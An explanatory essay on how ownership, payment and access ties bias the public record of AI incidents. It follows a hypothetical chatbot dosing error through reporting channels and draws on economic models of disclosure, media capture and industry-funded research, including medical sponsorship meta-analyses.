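# Financial conflicts of interest in the public evidence on AI deployments and incidents

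## Where the public record on AI comes from and who pays for it

Most of what the public knows about how people use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and how those systems fail, comes from news reports, company statements, published studies and incident trackers. An incident tracker is a public database of reported AI incidents, which are events where an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Researchers classify these records, and forecasters use them to estimate how often a given kind of harm will happen.

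Many of the people and organisations behind this evidence have a financial tie to someone the evidence affects. A financial tie is any ownership stake, payment or valued access that links a source to a party with an interest in what the source says. A source with such a tie is a tied source, and a source without one is an independent source. The labels depend on the story, so a newspaper that sells advertising to one AI company is a tied source on that company but may be an independent one on its rivals. Scholars of medicine and tobacco have studied the effects of such ties for decades. Similar work on AI is recent, and the companies hold much of the data it needs.

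### From the ward to the forecast

Suppose a hospital licenses a chatbot from a software company and lets inpatients ask it about their medicines. One patient, recovering from a hip operation, takes methotrexate for arthritis. Arthritis patients take that drug once a week, and a daily dose can kill. She asks the chatbot about her tablets, and it gives her weekly dose as a daily one. Four days later a nurse sees sores in her mouth, counts the tablets and calls a doctor. The patient recovers after ten extra days in hospital. The error is realistic. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for hospitals to review failures of clinical AI, and one of its illustrative cases is a tool that accepts a daily methotrexate dose from a misleading pill bottle.

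The nurse is the first person who can report the event. She may attribute the overdose to the patient's confusion, in which case nobody outside the room will connect it with AI. If she asks where the patient got the dose, she can write down the question, the answer, the correct dose and the harm. Mui and colleagues expect frontline staff to record only this much. An investigator has to collect the model version, the audit logs and the details of the vendor's controls, and may find that nobody kept them.

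Managers then decide where the nurse's report goes, and US rules leave them a good deal of room. Under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* for medical devices, a hospital has ten working days to tell both the agency and the manufacturer about a death that a device may have caused. It reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the agency if it does not know who the manufacturer is. The agency otherwise sees the hospital's injury reports only in an annual summary. The hospital can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. These rules apply only if the chatbot counts as a medical device, which is unclear. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency's January 2026 guidance covers software for health professionals but not software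 for patients.

The managers could also voluntarily write to ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit that opened its confidential problem-reporting service to AI errors in August 2026. Their own inquiry will probably stay secret, as the law allows. *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product*, a page from the US health department, explains that a 2005 law protects what providers gather and write when they report and analyse medical errors, with narrow exceptions. Congress wanted staff to report mistakes without fear, but as a result the public may hear nothing even when everyone at the hospital behaves well.

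The software company now has the hospital's report and, unlike the hospital, can look up the conversation. If the chatbot is a device, the company has 30 calendar days from learning of the injury to tell the FDA that its product may have caused or contributed to it. An employee has to judge whether the complaint meets that test. If the chatbot is not a device, the company has far more freedom. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) object that a provider reporting on itself decides what counts as a harm worth reporting. They begin with a real patient, a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment, and they never recovered the conversation.

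After fixing a fault in its AI system, a company can publish an account or say nothing, and its engineers may write a careful analysis either way. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can gather the fullest incident data on their own systems, but that outsiders cannot use records that stay inside the firm.

Suppose the company says nothing and the patient's daughter calls a local newspaper. Calls like hers matter because providers cannot detect every harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some harms come to light only if the people affected report them to the company, the police or the press. The reporter asks the hospital, which cites confidentiality, and the company, which sends a three-sentence reply. An editor decides whether the story runs, at what length and under what headline. Ten other outlets then rewrite it. The daughter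 is the main origin of all eleven articles, meaning the first-hand source from which they derive.

Two trackers could record the story. The AI Incident Database is public and takes submissions from anyone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that scans the news. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), both depend heavily on news articles and share the limits of news reporting. If the newspaper's editor had dropped the story, it probably wouldn't appear in either tracker.

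An editor must still accept the case before it enters the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, a harm or near harm, and an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way. The overdose meets these criteria. If the nurse had caught the error before the first tablet, it would count as a near harm, because someone outside the system prevented the injury. If the patient had ignored the answer, editors would normally treat it as a product fault and leave it out of the incident list. According to the guide, the database records allegations and does not judge them. The guide also tells editors to attach all reports of one event to one record, so the eleven articles count as a single incident and do not inflate the number of events. Readers could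 still mistake the eleven articles for eleven independent sources.

To estimate how often hospital chatbots injure patients, a forecaster needs to know exposure, the amount of use that gives a harm the chance to occur, as well as the number of incidents. One overdose in 2,000 conversations is alarming, but one in 20 million may be better than the pharmacist's record. The forecasting model in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) therefore uses estimates of exposure alongside incident counts, and corrects for late reports and surges of public attention. The forecaster chooses which records to count and which exposure figure to trust. The software company, which probably has the best figure, decides whether to release it.

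### Ownership, payment and access

Several of the people who handled the overdose could have had money at stake, and the ties take different forms.

Ownership means a stake in the business that the report could help or hurt. If the software company's largest shareholder buys the local newspaper, the editor may hesitate to run the daughter's story even if the new owner never calls the newsroom. A researcher who owns shares in the company has the same kind of tie, and the tie is most direct when a company describes its own product.

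Payment covers advertising, grants, consulting fees and licensing deals, which are contracts under which an AI company pays a publisher to use its content. Say the newspaper earns a tenth of its revenue from such a deal with the chatbot's maker, and the deal is up for renewal in the spring. The maker has no say over what the paper prints, but the paper's managers can do the arithmetic. (Neither example is far-fetched: AI companies have bought media outlets and paid others.)

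Access dependence is reliance on a company for interviews, early products, data or systems that it can withdraw. For example, a health technology reporter who relies on a company's briefings and early demonstrations might stop being invited after publishing a critical article. The company would have broken no contract, and no one's accounts would show the loss. Academics face the same pressure over data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a field in which the companies under study control the data and can grant or revoke access to it. The paper adds that researchers disagree about whether to declare special access as a competing interest, which probably makes access the tie that readers are least likely to find in a disclosure note.

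The hospital has ties too. It paid for the chatbot, and it may get a discount for acting as the vendor's showcase customer.

### Falsehood, emphasis and selection

A financial tie can distort the record by leading someone to make a false statement. For example, a company's spokesman might say that its chatbot never recommended a daily dose when the log contains such a recommendation. This lie is risky because a court or a former employee with the log can expose it.

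News coverage can be accurate and still slanted by what it emphasizes. One newspaper might report that a chatbot has shortened the queue for the hospital pharmacist and mention an overdose only in the fourteenth paragraph, while another leads with the overdose and leaves out the thousands of routine answers. *News Consumption and Media Bias* describes the same thing in political coverage, where competing outlets get their facts right but leave readers with very different impressions through what they omit and stress. A reader who compares the two chatbot articles can at least see the difference.

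Selection distorts the evidence when people study, publish or record some findings or events and not others, even if every report is true. It can leave out an event entirely, so there may be no second article to compare. Suppose two chatbots each injure 40 patients in a year, in the same number of conversations. The first one's maker puts confidentiality clauses in its hospital contracts and is on good terms with the press, and two of its 40 injuries reach a tracker. The second maker has neither advantage, and ten of its injuries reach the tracker. All twelve records are correct, but a forecaster who relies on them will conclude that the second chatbot is five times as dangerous as the first. Fact-checking the records won't reveal the mistake, because it comes from the 68 injuries that nobody recorded.

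Selection is the hardest of these distortions to detect. A reader can check a published statement against other evidence, but checking for selection requires knowing what could have been published and wasn't, and often only the interested party knows that. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call burying inconvenient internal research perhaps the simplest and "least detectable" way for an industry to hold back evidence. Selection can also bias the literature when the researchers are honest. A company can find scientists whose methods already tend to give results it likes, fund them and never interfere again. The literature then shifts toward those results because the funded scientists publish more than their colleagues.

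The public record can also be selective without financial ties. Nurses may be too busy to report incidents, and a patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never link a late diagnosis to that conversation, as DeVerna and colleagues point out. When there is a financial tie, it also biases the selection in a particular direction.

### A conflict of interest is not yet a bias

A conflict of interest exists when a financial tie gives a source a reason to report something other than what it found. It does not show that the source misreported anything. The newspaper with the licensing deal may still put the overdose on its front page, and an independent newspaper may get the drug wrong.

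The distinction between having a conflict of interest and giving in to it comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which a US expert committee wrote in 2009, describes a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence on professional judgment. Pointing out a conflict is therefore a judgment about the situation, not the person. The committee counts ambition and favours to friends among the interests that can interfere with judgment. It concentrates on money because money is easier to identify and measure, and does not claim that money corrupts more.

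The committee disagrees with professionals who, as they often do, reply that others should judge their work and ignore their finances. It argues that most readers cannot judge the work, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. This argument is especially strong for AI incidents, where the decisive evidence is often a private log. It supports taking a financial tie into account when the work is hard to check, but not dismissing the work, and it is weaker when the log or the data are open.

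Financial ties can also push coverage towards alarm. Suppose the local newspaper is suing the chatbot's maker for copying its articles, so it gains if the maker looks reckless. Or suppose a foundation that campaigns against the AI industry pays the reporter's salary, or the daughter's account comes through a lawyer who will take a share of any damages. CBS News's *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) also originated in a lawsuit, one alleging that ChatGPT broke California law when it advised a man on treatment for his mental health. The plaintiff may be entirely right, but he and the company both have a stake in whether people believe him.

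Opposing financial interests don't necessarily cancel out, because they tend to affect the reporting of different events. An AI maker has most reason to keep quiet about small, repeated errors that only its staff can see, while a lawyer has most reason to publicise a grave injury to a sympathetic client. The public record could then include too few of the small errors and too large a share of the grave injuries, and averaging the two sources would not describe either accurately.

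The same financial tie can even make a report more persuasive. How much a report should change readers' minds depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The software company would probably announce that its chatbot is safe in either case, so the announcement should hardly change anyone's mind. The company would be very unlikely to admit to the wrong dose unless the dose was wrong, so that admission deserves more weight than the same words from a stranger. Most reports on AI fall somewhere between a self-serving denial and a damaging admission, and for those it is hard to judge how much more or less weight to give a report because of who made or funded it.

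## Models of biased reporting and experiments on how readers correct for it

### What a silence is worth

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a hospital chatbot has a certain dosing fault at 20%. Two newspapers have looked into the product. One is independent and would report the fault, if it existed, half the time. The other sells advertising to the chatbot's maker and would report it 30% of the time. Neither would invent a fault. Six months later, neither has reported the fault.

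Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that a chatbot is faulty when a newspaper reports nothing about it. Out of 1,000 chatbots like this one, 200 have the fault and 800 don't. The independent newspaper would miss or drop 100 of the faults and would also be silent about the 800 sound chatbots, so 100 of its 900 silences, or 11%, would hide a fault. The tied newspaper would be silent about 140 of the faulty chatbots and all 800 sound ones, so 140 of its 940 silences, or 15%, would hide a fault. The independent newspaper's silence is therefore only slightly more reassuring.

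The gap widens as more newspapers stay silent. If five independent newspapers had each investigated and stayed silent, the probability of a fault would fall below 1%. With five tied newspapers it would be 4%. Both figures assume that each newspaper decides separately. If all five tied newspapers depend on the same advertiser and would drop the same stories, their silence gives no more evidence than the silence of one, and the probability rises back to 15%.

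To interpret reports, the example must also include false alarms, which real sources sometimes raise. Suppose that when there is no fault, the independent newspaper reports one 5% of the time. The tied newspaper does so only 1% of the time, because it checks a story harder when it will upset an advertiser. Suppose also that a law firm suing the maker complains readily, whether or not there is a fault.

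| Source | Reports a real fault | Reports a nonexistent fault | Probability of a fault after a report | Probability of a fault after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent newspaper | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |
| Newspaper tied to the maker | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| Law firm suing the maker | 90% | 45% | 33% | 4% |

The tied newspaper reports faults less often than the independent one, but its reports are stronger evidence. They have a likelihood ratio of 30, compared with 10 for the independent paper's and 2 for the law firm's. This is why an admission against interest carries so much weight. The law firm's complaint changes the forecaster's estimate only a little, but its silence is the most reassuring of the three, because it would almost certainly have complained about a real fault.

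I made up these percentages, and the result depends on them. An admission deserves extra weight only if it hurts the source's interests. A company may admit a small fault to draw attention away from a large one. An AI developer that warns the public about its model's dangerous abilities may also be advertising the model, and if it would issue the same warning about a weaker model, the warning is hardly evidence that the model is dangerous.

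### How sceptical readers can force disclosure

In theory, readers can make withholding information unprofitable. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, which later economists call unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can reveal or conceal each one but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. He earns a commission, and the buyer buys more if she thinks the product is better.

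Suppose five chatbot makers have error rates of one, two, three, four and five per thousand answers, and each knows its own rate. If all five stayed silent, hospitals would assume each had the average rate of three, so the makers with rates of one and two would rather publish. Hospitals then know that the silent makers average four, so the maker with a rate of three publishes as well, and then the maker with four does. The last maker can stay silent, but hospitals will infer that its rate is five.

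In Milgrom's general proof, the salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reveals must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the full data would, and her estimate is never too low. If she understands how he chooses what to reveal, her estimate is also right on average, so it can't be too high either. The salesman must therefore in effect be telling her everything that bears on her decision.

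The argument fails if the buyer doesn't know whether the salesman has anything to conceal. Milgrom's buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he suggested that a more realistic model would make the amount of data uncertain. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold forecasts even though releasing them would not hurt the firm's earnings. Dye's explanation is that investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast at all, so silence becomes, in the words of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), "indistinguishable from ignorance".

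In the earlier chatbot example, if each maker has only a 50% chance of having measured its error rate, and all five rates are equally likely, makers that find one, two or three errors will publish. Those that find four or five will stay silent, and hospitals can't tell them from makers that never measured. A hospital that reasons correctly will estimate about 3.4 errors for a silent maker, which is too low for those withholding bad results and slightly too high, on average, for those that never measured. If instead 90% of makers had measured, only those that found five errors would stay silent.

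So it matters whether outsiders can find out that a test took place, even if they never see the result. A later paper by Dye, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, models investors who sometimes learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the less favorable news has to be for the firm to release it. A rule requiring AI companies to publish a list of the safety tests they had run would probably lead them to release some of the results too.

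A company can get around this by not running the test. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount the allegations of four Meta employees who gave internal documents to the US Congress. The employees said Meta's lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators. They also accused the company of deleting evidence of harm, and Meta replied that any deletions protected the privacy of minors. In Dye's model, chance determines whether managers have information, so a company that can choose not to learn something has a safer way to hide than those managers do.

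Disclosure costs can also stop the unravelling, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that they do so only if they outweigh what some managers would gain by speaking. *Information Divergence* finds that when information goes stale, even a tiny cost of certifying its age keeps the holders of the oldest observations silent, because an old observation and a slightly older one are worth nearly the same. Test results for a chatbot that its maker updates every few weeks would go stale in this way.

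In a variant of Milgrom's model, a buyer has time to take in only a few of the salesman's data points, and he shows her the most favourable ones. She is perfectly sceptical, so she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst she has seen. This keeps her from being misled, but she still doesn't learn what the others were. Anyone who reads a company's two-page summary of a 200-page safety evaluation is in the same position.

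Real readers are less sceptical than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose it or withhold it. The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, and the senders, whose beliefs about the receivers were right on average, took advantage of this. The receivers lacked repeated feedback. People who read about AI incidents rarely get any either, because they seldom learn later what silent companies withheld.

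### Buying the silence of many outlets

A company that can't count on fooling readers may try to keep the news from reaching them. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, modelled how a government might suppress news when the press is formally free. If the government is bad, the media may obtain proof of it, and the government can then privately offer each outlet something to suppress the proof. An outlet that is the only one to print the proof wins the whole audience, and if several outlets print it, they share the audience.

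Suppose a scoop is worth $1 million to an outlet that runs it alone, and staying in office is worth $11 million to the government. Getting $1 million to an outlet costs the government $2 million, because it has to disguise the payment or route it through some favour. If there are five outlets and all of them run the story, each earns only $200,000. But the government has to pay each one the full $1 million to stay silent, because an outlet that refuses while the others accept can run the story alone. Silencing five outlets therefore costs $10 million, which is worth paying, and silencing six costs $12 million, which isn't.

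In general, the government buys the press only if n × τ × a is no larger than r. Here n is the number of outlets, τ is what it costs the government to deliver a dollar of benefit, a is the value to an outlet of being the only one to report the story, and r is what the government gains from silence. Having more outlets therefore protects the public, and so does anything that makes favours harder to deliver, such as owners having no other business that the government could help.

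Besley and Prat also consider a government that can offer only access, for example an interview with the prime minister. An interview is worth less to an outlet when its rivals get one too, so if there are enough outlets, it is worth less than the scoop, and somebody will publish. In another version, the outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, and the government captures only the best newsrooms, because the weak ones seldom find anything worth suppressing.

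In the two economists' data from 88 countries, the head of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large share of the newspaper market, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Corruption scores were also worse where the state's share was large. The economists call this evidence crude and do not read it causally, which seems right, since leaders who stay in power longer have more time to acquire newspapers.

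Besley and Prat's model has a single payer who must win over each outlet from scratch. They did not model an AI company that already pays all the outlets for something else, but such a company is in a stronger position, partly because it can pass favours through its existing advertising or licensing contracts. If that stops it losing half the money in the transfer, silencing each outlet costs $1 million instead of $2 million, and the same $11 million will silence eleven outlets instead of five.

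A licensing fee also differs from an interview in that it keeps its value when competitors receive one. If each newspaper's annual fee is worth more than a sole scoop, and each editor expects a damaging story to end the contract, then every newspaper has a reason not to publish the story, however many newspapers there are. The company doesn't have to make a threat or pay anything extra, because it wanted the articles anyway. The argument is weakest in assuming that editors expect to lose the contract, since a company that cancels after a critical article gives the press a second story and loses content it may need.

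If a payer did capture the whole press, the forecaster with the 20% prior would learn nothing from its silence and would stay at 20%. The model is a simplification in which outlets care only about money, all hold the same proof and print only what they can prove. Besley and Prat mention other models in which bias comes from reporters' ideology or from readers who want their own views confirmed, and in those models more outlets can mean more bias. Economists have since looked for the influence of payers in actual coverage, for example in how newspapers that depend on car advertising report car recalls.

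### A biased literature from honest researchers

Research can mislead even when nobody withholds results. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent heart attacks. A large randomized trial found in 1989 that the drugs greatly increased the odds of dying, and one estimate puts the toll at tens of thousands of deaths or more. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, trace the disaster to an honest disagreement about method. A group at Harvard wanted to judge the drugs by whether patients survived, which takes years. Others, such as the cardiologist Joel Morganroth, counted irregular heartbeats, which takes days or weeks.

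Drug companies funded researchers who tested heart drugs by counting irregular heartbeats. The money did not change the views of Morganroth, one of these researchers. But the funded researchers published more, organised the symposia, wrote the textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels, and their method became the default even for researchers without company money. When one of them, Robert Winkle, noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more strictly, the companies cancelled his contracts. Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection.

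Money might still have influenced these researchers unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which it can't. Twenty researchers try to find out whether patients do better with or without a drug. Patients recover 45% of the time with it and 50% of the time without it. Each researcher measures success slightly differently, so some see the drug as better than it is and others as worse. They test whichever option they currently believe is better, share the results, and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer learns the methods of one of the others, most likely a productive one.

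The company in the simulation acts only by paying for extra trials by researchers whose methods favor the drug beyond a set threshold. These trials give the whole community more misleading data and make the funded researchers more likely to train newcomers. Even modest funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer. The company had no effect when all the researchers used the same methods, because it could not select among them. Differences in method also did some harm without a company, since a few researchers with a bad measure can mislead the rest, and the funding made this problem worse.

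Holman and Bruner found that public funding, an obvious remedy, can backfire. When a public agency in their model funded the most productive researchers, it rewarded those whom the company had already made productive. The agency helped only if it ignored company-funded work when judging productivity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that a real agency could do this, because researchers' disclosures of funding are unreliable.

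They also object that Holman and Bruner's company knows from the start how each researcher's methods will turn out, which no real company could. In their own version, the company has to learn, round by round, which researchers tend to produce results it likes. It still disrupted the community's consensus, and did so more easily when methods varied more. Handing out some grants at random counteracted the effect, which is attractive because a lottery doesn't require anyone to know who took company money.

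Disclosure in technology research gives some support to their doubts about the selective policy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had received funding or fellowships from the company. They then searched a large index of scholarly work and found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's money. The first count is of people and the second is of papers, and some recipients may never have published on the work. But they also found several papers whose authors disclosed company funding and then declared no competing interests.

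Technology companies can select researchers by granting access as well as money. For its study of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to the company. They could choose their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data project, and Meta had to approve the experimental designs. The project's outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Nobody in this account did anything improper, but top journals favor large datasets, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect the chosen researchers to rise faster than their peers and later to edit and review the work of others. The same could happen in research on chatbots.

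### Sharing only the convenient results

A company can distort what people believe about research without funding any. In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that played up independent findings that suited the industry. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated this tactic, which they call selective sharing. Their scientists test an uncertain theory that is in fact slightly better than the established one. Policy makers begin sceptical of the new theory and do no research themselves. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on every genuine result that favours the worse theory.

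In many of the simulations, the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. The propagandist shared real studies that pointed the wrong way by chance, and nobody faked or suppressed any results. If the better option succeeds 55% of the time and the established one 50%, a study with ten subjects will point the wrong way about 26% of the time. With 100 subjects that falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 to less than one in a thousand. A propagandist therefore has plenty to share in a field with many small studies, but almost nothing if the field has only a few large ones.

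Hiring more scientists doesn't necessarily help, because if policy makers can listen to only a fixed number of them, the extra scientists produce more flukes for the propagandist to collect. Long scientific disputes can also hurt, because they give the propagandist more time. Both findings are worrying for AI, where small studies of new systems appear every day and few readers can follow more than a handful of sources.

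In a second version of the model, the propagandist runs its own studies, by the same methods as everyone else, and publishes only those that favor its position. Its best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. With resources for 1,000 observations, it could run 1,000 studies of one observation each and publish the 450 or so in which the better option failed. One study of 1,000 observations would almost certainly give the right answer, leaving it nothing to publish. Selective sharing often misled policy makers more than the propagandist's own studies did, although it interferes less with the science.

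Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a reporter who tries to be fair by sharing one result for each theory in every round. If no new study supports the weaker theory, the reporter repeats an old one. This slowed the policy makers' acceptance of the better theory, although the reporter had no stake in the outcome.

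The policy makers in these simulations update correctly on every result they see but fail to consider why they are seeing it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) calls the resulting belief naive, meaning the belief of someone who assumes that the sender has disclosed every experiment. Policy makers would be much harder to fool if they allowed for what the sender may be hiding, as the reader does in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025). By doing so, she ends up with the same beliefs as if the sender had promised in advance to publish whatever it found, even though she doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run.

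Weatherall and colleagues also let a policy maker count the same result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. They defend this as realistic because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but left the pattern much the same. A reader can avoid double counting by tracing each report to its origin.

How far these simulation results apply to real industries is a matter of judgment. Weatherall and colleagues present their simulation as a supplement to the historical record on tobacco, which already shows that the industry used these tactics. The record on technology companies is thinner. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Facebook paper reporting that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. Facebook had presumably tried other measures, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by the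 company on a measure that failed. Hate speech also peaked and declined on other platforms in the same period, so Facebook may not have caused the fall.

Companies can also tilt results through their choice of statistical standards. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta's researchers accepted a benefit to users' well-being at a lenient threshold, a p-value below 0.1. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) The studies of the 2020 election used a stricter test. In those studies, leaving the platform cut votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers did not treat the effect as significant, though it would have passed the lenient threshold. I wouldn't fault the election studies for making this correction, which is good practice,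 but readers can be misled when they compare benefits with harms that had to pass a stricter test.

### What readers do when they know about the money

All these models raise the practical question of whether people who learn of a financial tie adjust for it by the right amount. Kesselheim and colleagues tested this on doctors in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). They sent abstracts describing trials of three invented drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the abstract named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or named no funder.

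The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones. Their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one. Naming a company as the funder cut the odds of prescribing by about a third compared with naming no funder, and by about half compared with naming the NIH. The doctors also rated the same trial as less rigorous when a company was named as its funder. The effect of naming a company was about the same for rigorous trials as for poor ones.

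Some penalty is reasonable even for an excellent trial, because industrial selection affects which trials exist and selective publication affects which of them readers see. A doctor can't check for either by reading one abstract. A rigorous design would answer most of the worry if the only danger were a corrupt or careless researcher. Holman and Bruner quote three industry scientists who disagree with such a penalty. They argue that company and university researchers come from the same institutions and have the same training, so suspicion of affiliation is "completely irrational". The experiment can't show whether the doctors' penalty was the right size, because the drugs were invented and had no true effects.

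In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore used a task with a right answer. Some participants estimated the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. In one group, the advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimates were high, and the estimators learned of this conflict in only one of them.

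The conflict raised the average advice from about $16 to about $20, and disclosing it raised the advice further, to about $24. The authors suggest that disclosure freed the advisers from guilt, since they had given fair warning, and also led them to exaggerate in anticipation of the discount. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 on average, which was not enough. Final estimates averaged about $14 with honest advisers, $17 with an undisclosed conflict and $18 with a disclosed one, so disclosure made the estimators slightly less accurate.

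The advisers and estimators were strangers playing for small sums, and the advisers had no reputation to lose. Scientists and newspapers do, so I expect them to exaggerate less after disclosing a conflict. The estimators' failure seems more likely to carry over. They knew the advice was biased and in which direction, but not by how much, and a number is hard to ignore once heard. A reader who learns that an AI company paid for a study of its own product's accuracy has the same difficulty.

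Both experiments gave people the disclosure and immediately asked for a judgment. Readers of technology research often get neither a disclosure nor a request for a judgment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that, in their experience, most reviewers and editors in the field are unaware of how industry ties can bias research and rarely consider them. Readers may therefore not make even the partial correction for AI company funding that the estimators made with the coins.

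## Comparisons of company-funded and independent research

A reader who wants to correct for company funding needs to know how much difference it usually makes. Medical researchers have measured this directly since the mid-1990s by gathering many studies of the same kind of product, sorting them by funder, and counting how often each group favours the product. The sorting is fairly easy because most reports of drug trials name their funder.

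### Drug and device trials

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues pooled these counts in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), written for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers, each comparing company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

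Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) of 1.17 to 1.37. They were 1.34 times as likely to describe their results favourably in their conclusions, with an interval of 1.19 to 1.51.

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies of a class of drug favour it, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies do. If only 20 of the independent studies favour it, about 25 of the company-funded ones do. Readers can't tell from the ratio alone which case applies or how much benefit the studies report. Nineteen of the papers compared the size of the benefit, but their results varied and were reported too differently for the reviewers to pool.

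The ratio also doesn't show that the 14 extra favourable studies are wrong, since some independent trials may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Even if all 14 were wrong, nobody could identify them among the 64. The ratio describes a large group of studies, and using it to discount a single study requires further assumptions.

Cochrane's reviewers write that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, a causal claim that these counts can't support. A company that drops its weak drugs early will have more successful trials than a university that tests whatever interests its staff, without wrongdoing by either. The reviewers also had interests of their own, as they had written some of the papers they pooled, and a law firm seeking a class action over testosterone supplements had retained one of them as an expert witness.

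The conclusions of company-funded papers were also less likely to agree with the papers' own results, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) across six papers. If 90 of 100 independent studies had matching conclusions, about 75 of 100 company-funded ones would. A doctor with only ten minutes for a company-funded trial would therefore do better to read the results than the conclusions.

The evidence is weakest on harms. Cochrane's summary describes company-funded and other studies as having "similar harms results", but the ratio, based on only four papers, was 1.37 with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. Company-funded studies could be anywhere from about a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to report favourable results on harms. The reviewers graded this evidence as very low in quality, compared with moderate for the results on benefits and low for the conclusions. The medical figures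 are therefore least informative for judging reports of AI incidents, which concern harms.

The gap also varies by field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical trials, lists 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery. Five found that sponsored trials had more positive results, and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, and neither found a link.

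Research on drinks is at the other extreme. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Thirty-five of them tested a drink by intervening, for example by giving it to volunteers. None of the 16 funded entirely by the drinks industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

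### Trials that never reached the journals

Selective publication could produce a gap like the one Cochrane found even if every trial were sound. Antidepressants offer a rare chance to measure this effect, because companies seeking US approval for a drug must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, so the agency's files include trials that no journal published.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared FDA files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to the journal articles on those trials. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and three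 appeared with results that matched the FDA's judgment.

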